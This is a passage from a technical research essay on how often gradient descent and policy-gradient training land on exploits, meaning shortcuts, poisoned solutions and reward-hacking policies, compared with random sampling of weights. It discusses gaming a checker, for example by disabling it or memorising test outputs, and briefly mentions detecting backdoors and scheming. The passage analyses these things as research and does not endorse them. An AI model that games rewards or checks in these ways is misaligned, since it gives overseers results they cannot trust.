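Random sampling has an even larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalises. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare gradient descent to cooling a liquid so fast that it turns into glass. The parameters get stuck in a solution that fits the training data but fails on other data, even though solutions that generalise take up more volume. The researchers designed an optimiser to explore more widely, and networks trained with it generalised without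 the delay.

Gradient descent can therefore find either good or bad solutions more often than their prior volume would predict. It found good solutions more often than random sampling did in Peleg and Hein's experiments, while in grokking it at first finds bad solutions more often than predicted.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, had used much larger training sets. So they used Wang-Landau sampling to study the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images and ten classes instead of two. For each network, they found the test accuracy with the most volume among parameter settings that made no training errors. A random draw from these settings would very probably have an accuracy close to this value.

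The table shows the results for their base network on MNIST. The last two columns, calculated here from the accuracies, show how many times higher the odds of a correct answer are with training than with random sampling.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD | Odds multiplied by, full batch | Odds multiplied by, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
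| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.6 | 1.5 |

With full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. With SGD it fell from 27.4 to 6.7. Across all three networks and both image collections, the average gap for full-batch gradient descent fell from 26.8 points to 10.7. But the gap for the deeper network on MNIST fell to 8.3 points at 300 images and then rose to 12.6 at 600.

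Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits this pattern. However, Pakman and colleagues studied networks with weights of only −1 or 1. The trend is also less clear in odds than in percentage points, because the advantage in odds for full-batch gradient descent did not shrink between 300 and 600 images.

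For exploits, we care how rare networks like the trained ones are among random solutions, and a smaller accuracy gap may not mean they have become less rare. Pakman and colleagues found that the volume became more sharply concentrated around its peak as they added data. Near the peak, the logarithm of the volume falls roughly in proportion to the curvature times the squared distance from the peak. The gap shrank from 30.2 points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600, which divides the squared distance by about five. If the curvature grew more than fivefold, networks as accurate as the trained ones would be rarer among random solutions at 600 images than at 30.

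Extra training images improve random sampling on ordinary tasks because they rule out functions that generalise badly. But if an exploit and an honest solution both fit all the extra data, it rules out neither, so their relative odds under random sampling stay the same.

The extra data could still change the odds under training, because they change the gradients. The trend that Pakman and colleagues found therefore doesn't show whether the log-odds gap for an exploit would also shrink. Repeating both counts on the Boolean task with 16, 32 and 64 unflagged training inputs could test this.

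### Sharp solutions that generalise

Other work on the volume hypothesis looks at individual trained networks. People often assume that "flat" solutions, which tolerate large parameter changes and so have a large local volume, generalise better than "sharp" ones. Fan and colleagues tested this by training networks on different amounts of data and measuring each network's local volume on the same small training set.

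A network that correctly classifies all 60,000 MNIST training images also solves the task of classifying any 60 of them. Fan and colleagues found that such networks had much smaller local volumes on the 60-image task than networks trained on those 60 images alone. The networks that had learned the full set had a test accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for those trained on the 60 images, but training on the 60 images never produced the more accurate solutions.

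Adding data reduces the volume of almost all solutions, but at different rates. The large solutions that fit only the small training set shrink fastest, and eventually the solutions that generalise well are the largest ones left. On MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of colour photographs, the solution that training found at each dataset size was larger than the solutions from bigger datasets. This supports the idea that gradient descent tends to find large-volume solutions, but not the idea that large-volume solutions always generalise best.

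Most sharp solutions are still bad. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on extra images with wrong labels, the solutions had smaller local volumes than when the same number of extra images had correct labels. Adding about 3% wrongly labelled data was enough to make a noticeable difference. A small local volume can therefore indicate either a better rule or memorised mistakes.

In Fan and colleagues' grokking experiment, extending training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes raised test accuracy dramatically, while local volume steadily fell. This seems to contradict the work of Zhang, Shang and colleagues. But they estimate total volume, so both results can be right if each generalising solution is small and there are a great many of them. The straight-line method may also miss more of the region around the later solutions.

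An honest solution could have less volume than an exploit because it may need to get many things right that the training data don't test, while the exploit can leave them unspecified. The accurate digit classifiers had less volume than the poor ones for the same reason. On the 60-image task, adding the other 59,940 images made the good solution reachable. The equivalent for an exploit would be to add probe inputs with correct labels to the training data, so that the exploit no longer fits the data as well as the honest solution does.

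### What a factor of ten does to an exploit

On ordinary tasks, the direction of the gap depends on test accuracy, and most authors describe higher accuracy as a bias towards good solutions. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a solution generalises depends on the inputs one tests afterwards as well as on the training set. In the tie case, an exploit and an honest solution both get perfect scores on test inputs that resemble the training data, so the accuracy advantage that Peleg and Hein measured doesn't show whether SGD would favour the honest one.

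They found that SGD leads to wider margins between the classes, and this explanation for the advantage might also apply here. In the two-weight network, a wide margin favours whichever input has the larger scale. That input could be the intended signal or the leaked answer, so the same bias would reduce exploits in one task and increase them in another.

The effect of such a bias depends on the prior odds. Suppose training can raise or lower a solution's probability by a factor of up to ten, as it did for the common functions in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues. Training can then shift the odds between two solutions by a factor of up to 100, if it raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. The table shows the possible shares of exploits among networks that learn either solution.

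| Odds of exploit to honest under random sampling | Exploits if training shifts the odds by up to 10 | Exploits if training shifts the odds by up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.00001% to 0.001% | 0.000001% to 0.01% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.01% to 1% | 0.001% to 9% |
| 1 to 10 | 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 91% |
| 1 to 1 | 9% to 91% | 1% to 99% |

If the prior favors one kind of solution by a million to one, training will in practice find that kind, even if it shifts the odds somewhat. When the prior odds are even, the same shift could mean that almost none of the solutions are exploits, or almost all of them. In the two-weight network, for example, when the second input is 1.1 times the scale of the first, exploits make up 53% of the random draws that fit the training data, but their share approaches 100% as training continues indefinitely.

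On the seven-input network, a function's probability is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If that pattern holds throughout, two independently drawn random networks would compute functions whose probabilities are within a factor of ten of each other only about 5% of the time. For most such pairs, even a hundredfold shift in relative probability would not change which function is more likely.

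Exploits and honest solutions are probably closer than that. They have to agree on all the training data, and they often share most of their structure. In the Boolean task, the rules "first bit" and "first bit or flag" are both very simple compared with a typical function on 128 inputs. It is also easiest to count both solutions among random draws when the pair is closely matched, so experiments small enough for direct counting will tend to involve such pairs.

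The factor of ten comes from functions that were common in both samples, and it may not apply to rare ones. In the test by Mingard and colleagues with 20% random labels, most training runs ended at functions that random sampling had not found. The average error in that test was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for random samples. Prior odds of a million to one against an exploit would be strong evidence that it will be rare after training, but a few thousand training runs would still be worthwhile. If even a handful ended in the exploit, training would have raised its odds by a factor of a thousand or more.

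## Shortcuts and planted bad solutions: the closest existing measurements

No published study appears to make both counts for a labelled exploit or for a shortcut, which is an unintended rule that works on the training data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. The closest candidate, *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026), tracks how often a tiny logistic model learns a shortcut. It repeats the fit 1,400 times at each of 15 sample sizes, but does not draw weights at random. The repetitions use different data rather than different starting points. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, has only one best solution, so the starting point would not change the result.

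The remaining evidence comes from experiments on shortcuts that networks readily learn and experiments in which researchers deliberately train networks to fail on new data.

### Images in which every cue works

Scimeca and colleagues created a case very close to the tie case. They used images of simple shapes that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation, and divided the values of each property into three classes. In every training image, all four properties indicated the same class, so a network could get a perfect score by using any one of them. The data set is called "diagonal" because these images lie on the diagonal of a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns.

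The other combinations serve as probe inputs. For example, a small blue triangle has the scale of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer shows which cue it follows. A network that follows only colour scores 100% when its answers are graded by colour and 33.3% when they are graded by any other cue.

The researchers trained a feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three relied mostly on colour, with accuracy near 100% on that cue. The feedforward network and the transformer scored only about 33.3% on the other cues, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied most on scale. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but the preference was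 weaker.

Ten runs are enough to show a strong preference but too few to measure rare outcomes. Even if all ten runs of one architecture follow colour, the true share of other solutions could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

When two cues fit the training data equally well, the exploit is whichever one the designer didn't intend. Training here almost always produces a network that sorts by colour, so it finds the exploit almost every time if the task was to sort by shape, but rarely if the task was to sort by colour.

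### Does the preferred cue fill more volume?

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that colour solutions are far more abundant in parameter space than the other solutions. They inferred this from several indirect measurements on ResNet20 and did not sample random networks to check it.

To get a network that followed each cue, they trained on all the combinations, labelled according to one cue at a time, because training on the diagonal set would nearly always have produced a network that followed colour. They then shifted each network's weights by a random amount, retrained it on the diagonal set for 50 passes, and checked which cue it followed. They measured the size of each cue's basin of attraction as the largest shift after which a network still returned to that cue. Colour had the largest basin, and networks that had followed other cues increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew.

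This test is circular because it uses the optimiser to measure the volume that is supposed to explain which solution the optimiser finds. It measures part of a basin of attraction, which is closer to training frequency than to prior volume. Colour could have a small prior volume and still score highly if, for example, it produced larger gradients early in training. Very large shifts also make the result almost inevitable. Once the shift is much larger than the trained weights, the network is practically starting from random parameters again, and we already know that such networks learn colour.

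The researchers also connected pairs of solutions with curves along which the loss on the diagonal set stayed near zero. Somewhere along each curve, the networks switched from one cue to the other. On the curve between colour and orientation, the networks kept following colour until close to the orientation end. The researchers took this as a sign that colour solutions are more abundant.

But a curve has only one dimension, so its length in a region can be a poor guide to the region's volume. For example, a curve could pass through two box-shaped regions in 1,000 dimensions. The first is nine units long in the direction of the curve and one unit wide in every other direction. The second is one unit long and 1.1 units wide. The first region contains 90% of the curve's length, but the second has about 10^40 times as much volume.

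The curves show that solutions that use different cues can lie in the same connected region of low training loss, which confirms the earlier worry about defining local volume by training loss.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn it with a training error below 1%. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 parameters were not enough to learn orientation. This ranking exactly matches the networks' order of preference, and fits the theory that simple functions have more prior volume.

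Still, we can't convert these sizes into odds. If each extra parameter counted as one bit in the simplicity bound (with a equal to 1), the upper limit for colour would be about 10^1,023 times the limit for scale, a number that nothing in the experiment justifies. The sizes also depend on what training could find, since a smaller network might be able to represent a cue that gradient descent never learns. Orientation may come last because this kind of network can barely represent it.

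The measurements don't fully agree with each other either:

| Measurement | Simple shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Preference in training, strongest first | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Size of shift survived, largest first | Colour, shape, scale, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Network size needed, smallest first | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Not measured |
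| Sharpest loss surface | Orientation | Gender |

The retraining test reverses the order of scale and shape. On faces, the loss rises most steeply around gender solutions, even though networks prefer gender to age. Networks retrained on faces also did not settle clearly on one cue. The evidence for greater volume is therefore strongest for colour compared with orientation, the two extremes, and weak for the cues in between.

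### Shortcuts in text

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, ran a similar experiment with the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the models on questions that several shortcuts could each answer. For questions about a passage, a model could look in the first sentence, find the sentence most similar to the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. Both models preferred the first sentence. For multiple-choice questions, the models learned to rely more on a word that tended to appear in correct options than on how many words an option shared with the passage and question.

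The loss surface tended to be flatter and deeper around the preferred shortcuts. Greater depth means lower training loss, so these shortcuts also had an advantage on the training objective, and flatness alone may not explain the preference.

The researchers also measured description length, the number of bits needed to record the correct answers with the model's help. They trained a model on a small part of the data, counted the bits needed to correct its predictions on the next part, retrained it on both parts, and so on. Random guessing would take 6,000 bits for 3,000 questions with four options each. On one set of that size, BERT needed about 520 bits when the telltale word gave the answer and 4,160 when word overlap did.

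RoBERTa's results on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about passages, were an exception to the match between description length and preference. The model preferred the first-sentence shortcut, even though it needed 4,220 bits for that shortcut and only 3,730 for the similar-sentence one. A short description here means that the model learned the shortcut from few examples. Like the retraining test, description length therefore measures what training does and not how often random parameters give the shortcut.

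Other results suggest influences that prior volume can't account for. Early in training, the models answering the multiple-choice questions relied more on word overlap than on the telltale word, so stopping then would have reversed the result. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that batch size and noise in the data jointly affect the balance between shortcuts and intended features. Batch size has no effect on random draws, so any shift it causes must come from training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that which solution is easiest depends on the architecture, data, loss function and optimiser together.

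### A shortcut in one pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, planted a shortcut by changing one pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 15.56% on normal test images, compared with 94.01% for one trained on the originals. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

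It was possible to classify the altered images accurately without the shortcut. A network trained on the original images classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 99.97% for the network that had learned the shortcut. Yet when a network trained on the originals was trained further on the altered images, it switched to the shortcut, even though it had started close to an honest solution.

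The difference of 0.45 percentage points is 225 of the 50,000 training images, so this is not strictly a tie. If each mistake carries a penalty of a factor of 99, as in the earlier example, the shortcut could win on score alone even if its prior volume were almost 450 orders of magnitude smaller.

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that gradient descent favours solutions near its starting point. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights had moved much less on the altered images than on the originals.

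They also found a much flatter loss surface around the shortcut network than around the normal one. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The loss near the trained weights was surprisingly flat when every even digit had a white patch in a corner, but formed a valley without the patch.

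Both comparisons measure the shortcut network on data that contain the shortcut and the normal network on data that do not, so a flatter surface could just mean that data with the shortcut are easier to classify. A fair test would measure both networks on the data with the shortcut, as Scimeca et al. and Shinoda et al. did for their competing shortcuts.

### Networks trained to fail on new data

The evidence on shortcuts suggests, if only weakly, that bad solutions can fill a lot of volume. Experiments with planted bad solutions point the other way. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks to classify the training images correctly and a separate set of images incorrectly. They used the loss

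$$L(\theta) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t} -\ln p_\theta(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p} -\ln\left[1-p_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

Here p_θ(x, y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y for image x. The first term is the usual loss on the training set D_t. The second is low when the network assigns low probability to the correct labels of the poison set D_p. The number β sets how much the poison set counts.

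A normal network and a poisoned one both classified all the training photographs of house numbers correctly, but they scored 97.1% and 28.2% on test images. The researchers estimated that the local volume around good solutions was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than around bad ones. Because volume multiplies across dimensions, a region needs to be only 9% wider in every direction to be that much larger in a network with 270,000 parameters, about the size of the one they trained on other photographs.

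The basic volume estimator can be off by more than this, so the result needed checking. Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment with their improved estimator on an image network with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned network again had less local volume, even when they measured changes in behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. Before that, the poison had mainly slowed its learning. Comparing volumes is therefore of little use for predicting which solution training will reach unless both networks fit the training data about equally well.

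Fan and colleagues found the same on two more image collections, with a few exceptions at low levels of poisoning. Their comparison with correctly labelled images, described earlier, suggests that the effect comes partly from having to satisfy extra requirements and partly from those requirements being wrong.

Retraining tests agree with the volume estimates here. In *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021), networks pushed away from a good solution went straight back to it when retrained, while those pushed away from a bad one tended to wander. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already argued that good solutions have larger basins of attraction than bad ones with the same training error, but it estimated basin size from the curvature of the loss.

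Shortcut solutions look broad, but poisoned networks have little volume because the poison images come from the same source as the training images. A poisoned network may have to label one picture of a 7 correctly and a very similar one incorrectly, and no simple rule separates the two. A network that classifies by colour needs no such exceptions. Huang and colleagues plotted the class boundaries of poisoned networks in a two-dimensional task. Many training points sat in small regions of their own class surrounded by the other class, or at the tips of narrow strips. A slight change to the weights moves these boundaries and misclassifies the points.

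An intended solution can also be fragile, which can make it hard to find even when it is simple. Huang and colleagues built a task in which a circle separates red points from blue ones. With a wide gap between the classes, networks consistently found the circle. With a narrow gap, they learned irregular borders that picked out some of the red points and kept away from the more numerous blue ones. The circle is easy to describe, but it would pass so close to the points that small changes in the weights would make it misclassify some of them.

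### One bad network or all of them

The local volume around one poisoned network doesn't give the total prior volume of bad solutions. Each solution might occupy a tiny volume, but there could be an enormous number of them. In the two-dimensional task, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they checked on the path of ordinary training.

In the Boolean task, suppose the grader ignores the 64 flagged inputs and a network gets exactly 32 of them wrong in no particular pattern. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose those 32 inputs, so specifying one choice takes about 61 bits. As in the earlier example with ten extra bits, the number of such functions could fully make up for the lower cap on each one's probability.

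A fair comparison requires the total volume of each class. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* comes closer to measuring this than the poisoning experiments do. Zhang, Shang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 67, using half of all possible input pairs. They used a version of Wang-Landau sampling to estimate the total volume of networks at each combination of training loss and test accuracy for the formulas x + y, x² + y, and x³ + xy² + y.

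For the first two formulas, the networks with the most volume at low training loss also did well on the test data. For the third, which the networks never learned in training, those with the most volume failed on the test data. Some states reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but they were not the most common. All three formulas are short by human standards, so volume presumably depends on how simple a rule is for the network rather than on paper.

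These totals differ somewhat from prior volumes because the researchers limited the weights to ranges somewhat like those that normal training covers, instead of weighting them by the distribution used to initialize training. The bad solutions are also defined only by low test accuracy, so they need not share any particular exploit.

Even so, the results show that training can depart far from what the volumes predict. On the two learnable formulas, most networks counted during the long memorising stage described earlier would have been memorisers, whereas the volumes predict mostly generalisers. The researchers found no low-volume bottleneck between memorising and generalising networks. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that this makes the generalising solutions reachable in principle but doesn't describe how training reaches them. When Zhang, Shang and colleagues held the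 overall size of the weights fixed, training stayed much closer to the networks with the most volume.

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates the two influences. For two classes of networks A and B, both with low training loss,

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{train}}(A)}{P_{\text{train}}(B)} = \ln\frac{V(A)}{V(B)} + \ln\frac{D(A)}{D(B)}$$

V is the prior volume of a class, and D is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability density there. If A is the exploits and B the honest solutions, the last term is the log-odds gap. In one version of the volume hypothesis, the volume term should be larger than the density term even at the end of training. During the memorising stage of grokking, the density term must be larger, because training favours the class with less volume.

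For labelled shortcuts, Scimeca and colleagues' ten runs per network give a rough estimate of the left side of this equation. The poisoning experiments measure only part of V, and they do so for different solutions. Neither measures the density term, so we still don't know whether gradient descent finds any particular shortcut more often than random sampling would.

### Simple cues and lists of exceptions

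These experiments suggest that exploits vary in volume. An exploit that follows one simple cue probably occupies a broad region of parameter space, while one that needs a separate exception for each case probably occupies a narrow region, though many such regions could add up to a large volume. Pakman and colleagues see volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, which would explain both patterns whether or not the designer wanted the solution.

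In the Boolean task, answering 1 to every flagged input is a simple rule, while giving flagged inputs an arbitrary list of answers requires exceptions. Disabling a checker is like the simple rule, because one action works for every puzzle, while memorising the expected output of each test is like the arbitrary list. If an experiment included only one of these kinds of exploit, researchers could easily misread a bias for or against simple rules as a bias for or against exploits.

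Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume can help reveal backdoors, scheming and other hidden behaviour. An unusually small volume might be a sign that a network has memorised many exceptions. But a network that has learned a simple exploit could have as much volume as one without an exploit, or more, in which case this check would miss it.

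## Exploits in policies trained by reinforcement learning

The networks in the experiments so far learned from a fixed list of examples, but in reinforcement learning a network learns from its own attempts, called episodes. The network, called a policy, gives every possible action a probability in each situation. After a batch of episodes, a policy gradient method raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than average and lowers the probability of those that earned less. Training can't directly strengthen an exploit that never comes up in an episode, because that exploit earns no reward. How often training ends in an exploit therefore depends on how likely the policy is to try it, which can be very different from the exploit's prior volume.

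Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions, and a bug gives full reward to any agent that moves up 20 times in a row. Random networks tend to produce the same output for every input. If each network always takes its top-scoring action, a sizeable share will move up every time, so the exploit has a large prior volume. But training usually starts from a policy that picks all four directions about equally often, which moves up 20 times in a row about once in a trillion episodes. A run of 100 million episodes would almost certainly miss the exploit, unless shorter streaks also earned some reward.

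### How early behaviours take over

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied this with a toy model in which a policy chooses among a few whole behaviours, such as solving the task, exploiting a flaw or failing. Each behaviour i has an adjustable number η_i, and its probability p_i is e^η_i divided by the sum of these terms for all behaviours. Write r_i for the average reward of behaviour i and r̄ for the average reward of the whole policy. The exact policy gradient then changes η_i at the rate

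$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Because of the factor p_i, a very rare behaviour barely gains, however well it pays.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, under this equation, behaviours that earn less than the highest reward eventually vanish. They also proved that, among behaviours tied for the highest reward, one that starts out more likely than another keeps becoming more likely relative to it as training continues.

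The second effect can be large. Suppose an exploit and an honest solution both earn a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and the policy starts with the exploit at 6% and the honest solution at 4%. Solving the equation shows that by the time the policy succeeds in 99% of episodes, the exploit produces 92% of the successes, up from 60%. If the policy starts with the same 60–40 split but succeeds half the time, the exploit's share rises only to 83%. A small early lead therefore matters more on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds at first.

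The equation averages over all possible episodes, while real training uses a sample of them. When Geodesic simulated sampled training starting from two equally good and equally likely behaviours, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. Whichever behaviour came up more in the first few batches gained probability, and so came up more in later ones. Outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps.

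Barzdukas and colleagues showed a similar kind of selection in a real network. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt starts with the label A and refuses when it starts with B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A prompts alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A prompts but fell from 40% to zero on B prompts, even though the questions were the same. The B prompts work like probe inputs, since the accuracy lost by choosing Alice shows up only on them. However, Alice earned more reward than Bob on the training prompts, so the two were not tied.

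### When the exploit pays more

Geodesic also modelled an exploit that always works, competing with an honest solution that the policy can carry out on only 80% of tasks. The average rewards are then 1 and 0.8. Writing h for the probability of the exploit and f for that of the honest solution, the equation above implies that the exploit gains on the honest solution when

$$h\,(1 - \bar r) > f\,(0.8 - \bar r)$$

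At the start, when nearly every attempt fails, r̄ is close to zero, and the honest solution's probability grows relative to the exploit's if it is already more than 1.25 times as high. As the policy improves, r̄ approaches 0.8 and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the exploit's probability starts to catch up. In the simulations, policies that began with a rare exploit learned the honest solution first and switched to the exploit if training went on long enough. With sampled episodes, some runs found the exploit early, even from starting points that had looked safe under the exact equation.

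The switch can take a very long time. For a policy that is otherwise entirely honest, the equation reduces to dh/dt = 0.4h²(1 − h)². An exploit that starts at 1% takes about 270 units of training time to reach 50%. One that starts at one in a million takes about 2.5 million units. The share of exploits among trained policies can therefore depend heavily on when the researcher stops training.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary policy gradient, trained on sampled actions, converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof covers a simple setting where each action has its own adjustable number and no two actions have the same average reward. Some faster variants don't have this guarantee. One is the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it affects the action probabilities. *Beyond variance reduction*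 (2020) shows that, with two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, this method has a positive probability of choosing the worse one forever.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) traces the difference to how fast a method commits to an action it keeps sampling. The ordinary method makes smaller updates as one action comes to dominate, so the chance of trying another action falls no faster than roughly 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If that chance is exactly 1/t from the second step on, the policy tries an alternative about 13 times in a million steps. If it falls as 1/t² instead, half of all runs never try an alternative, however long they last. A method that commits this quickly could settle permanently on an exploit, or on the intended solution before it finds an exploit with higher reward.

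These proofs say nothing about ties, and they don't cover neural networks, where strengthening one behaviour also changes others.

### Counting exploits among random policies

A researcher can find the share of exploits under random sampling by using random weight guessing, which is Guess and Check applied to policies. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) used it on five standard control tasks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. For each task, they drew 10,000 networks for each of three tiny architectures and ran each network for 20 episodes without training it. In CartPole, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and scores up to 200 points. Over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer averaged more than 195, which counts as solving the task.

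The other tasks were much harder. In three of the five, none of the networks reached the score that counts as a solution, even when the researchers repeated the test with offsets. This puts the probability of a solution below about 3 in 10,000 for each architecture.

One of these tasks was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. At least 99.9% of the networks with offsets got the lowest possible score. When nearly all networks score the same, a policy gradient has almost nothing to strengthen, so an exploit that scored even slightly above the minimum could take over long before any intended solution appeared.

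Oller and colleagues recorded only scores. To label exploits as well, a researcher could extend their procedure:

1. Make two copies of the task, one with a planted flaw in the reward and one without.
2. Draw a network at random and run it in both copies from the same starting states.
3. Record both scores, and whether the network triggered the flaw.
4. Count the network as honest if it passes in both copies without triggering the flaw, as an exploit if it passes only in the flawed copy, and as something else in all other cases.

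In CartPole, for example, the flaw could be that the program doesn't detect when the pole falls to the left. A network that always lets the pole fall left would get the maximum score in the flawed copy and a very low score in the copy without the flaw. The researcher would then train many policies in the flawed copy, classify them in the same way and calculate the log-odds gap.

To compare the two counts, random and trained policies need to choose actions by the same rule. Oller and colleagues' networks always took their top-scoring action, but a policy usually samples its actions during training. A random policy with small weights acts almost at random when it samples, so it would rarely pass, even if its top-scoring action were always right. Having both random and trained policies take their top-scoring action avoids this problem. Oller and colleagues also drew weights from a much wider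 distribution than the one normally used to start training, so a fair comparison would need new draws. They leave open how well their score distributions predict the success of learning algorithms.

### The trade-off between regret and complexity

Elliott and colleagues developed a theory of which policies should win as experience accumulates. They measure a policy with parameters w by its regret G(w), which is the highest achievable average reward minus the average reward the policy earns. After n episodes, their generalised posterior, the version of the Gibbs posterior mentioned earlier, gives w a probability density of

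$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

Here φ is the prior distribution of the parameters, D_n is the record of episodes, and Z makes the total probability 1. G_n(w) estimates the regret of w from the recorded episodes. Other policies produced those episodes, mostly earlier versions of the same network, so the estimate weights each episode by how likely w is to produce it relative to the policy that did. If w is twice as likely as that policy to take each of three actions in an episode, that episode counts eight times.

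This estimate is right on average but very optimistic about untried policies. If w would never produce any of the recorded episodes, all the weights are zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, the best possible value. In the example of the bug that rewards moving up, the posterior would treat the exploit and many useless policies as perfect before anyone had tried them. Ordinary policy gradient training would have no episode from which to learn the exploit.

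The main results of the theory apply when n is large. Around a local minimum of the regret, only parameters with a regret within about 1/n of the minimum keep much weight. Their volume shrinks roughly as n^−λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A region U around a minimum w₀ therefore has a total weight of roughly e^(−nG)·n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives its free energy:

$$F_n(U) \approx nG_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n$$

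The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that has lower regret but a higher LLC. Let δG be the difference in regret and δλ the difference in LLC, both taken as positive. The two free energies are equal when n·δG = δλ·log n, so the switch comes at a number of episodes n* given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

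Below n*, the posterior favours the simple policy. Above it, the posterior favours the one with less regret.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Elliott and colleagues tested these ideas on a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese task, using an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the other 60%. Each extra step cut the reward for reaching the cheese by 2%. Because there are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

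Training typically went through three phases, and regret dropped suddenly between them. The table gives the average LLC estimates from 25 independently trained networks.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
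| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The order of the phases matches the theory, because regret falls as the LLC rises. For the switch from phase 1 to phase 2, δλ is about 98. If we assume a regret difference of 0.05 for illustration, n*/log n* is 1,960, so the switch would come at n* ≈ 19,000 episodes. With the same regret difference, the switch from phase 2 to phase 3 would come at about 43,000 episodes.

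The timing doesn't match the prediction if we count every training episode towards n. Each update used 9,600 episodes, so the predicted switch at n = 19,000 would come around the second or third update. The formula the researchers fitted to their runs puts the actual switch to phase 2 at about update 990, after roughly 9.5 million episodes, or about 500 times later. A larger difference in regret would make the predicted switch even earlier. In the fit, the switch also comes later when the cheese is in the corner less often, although the researchers expected this to increase the incentive to leave phase 1.

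Elliott and colleagues present their predictions about training as qualitative and say that nobody has yet worked out exactly how this posterior relates to the distribution of policies that SGD produces. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order of the phases, but gives no reason to use n* to predict when a policy will change.

A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), measured how the complexity of each part of the network responds when particular starting states become more common. During phase 1, one small group of states stood out, in which the cheese was next to the top-left corner and the mouse was along the wall on the other side of the corner. Removing these states from training lowered the share of runs that reached phase 3 from 96 of 105 to 67 of 100. Removing the mirror-image states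 at the opposite corner made no significant difference (89 of 100).

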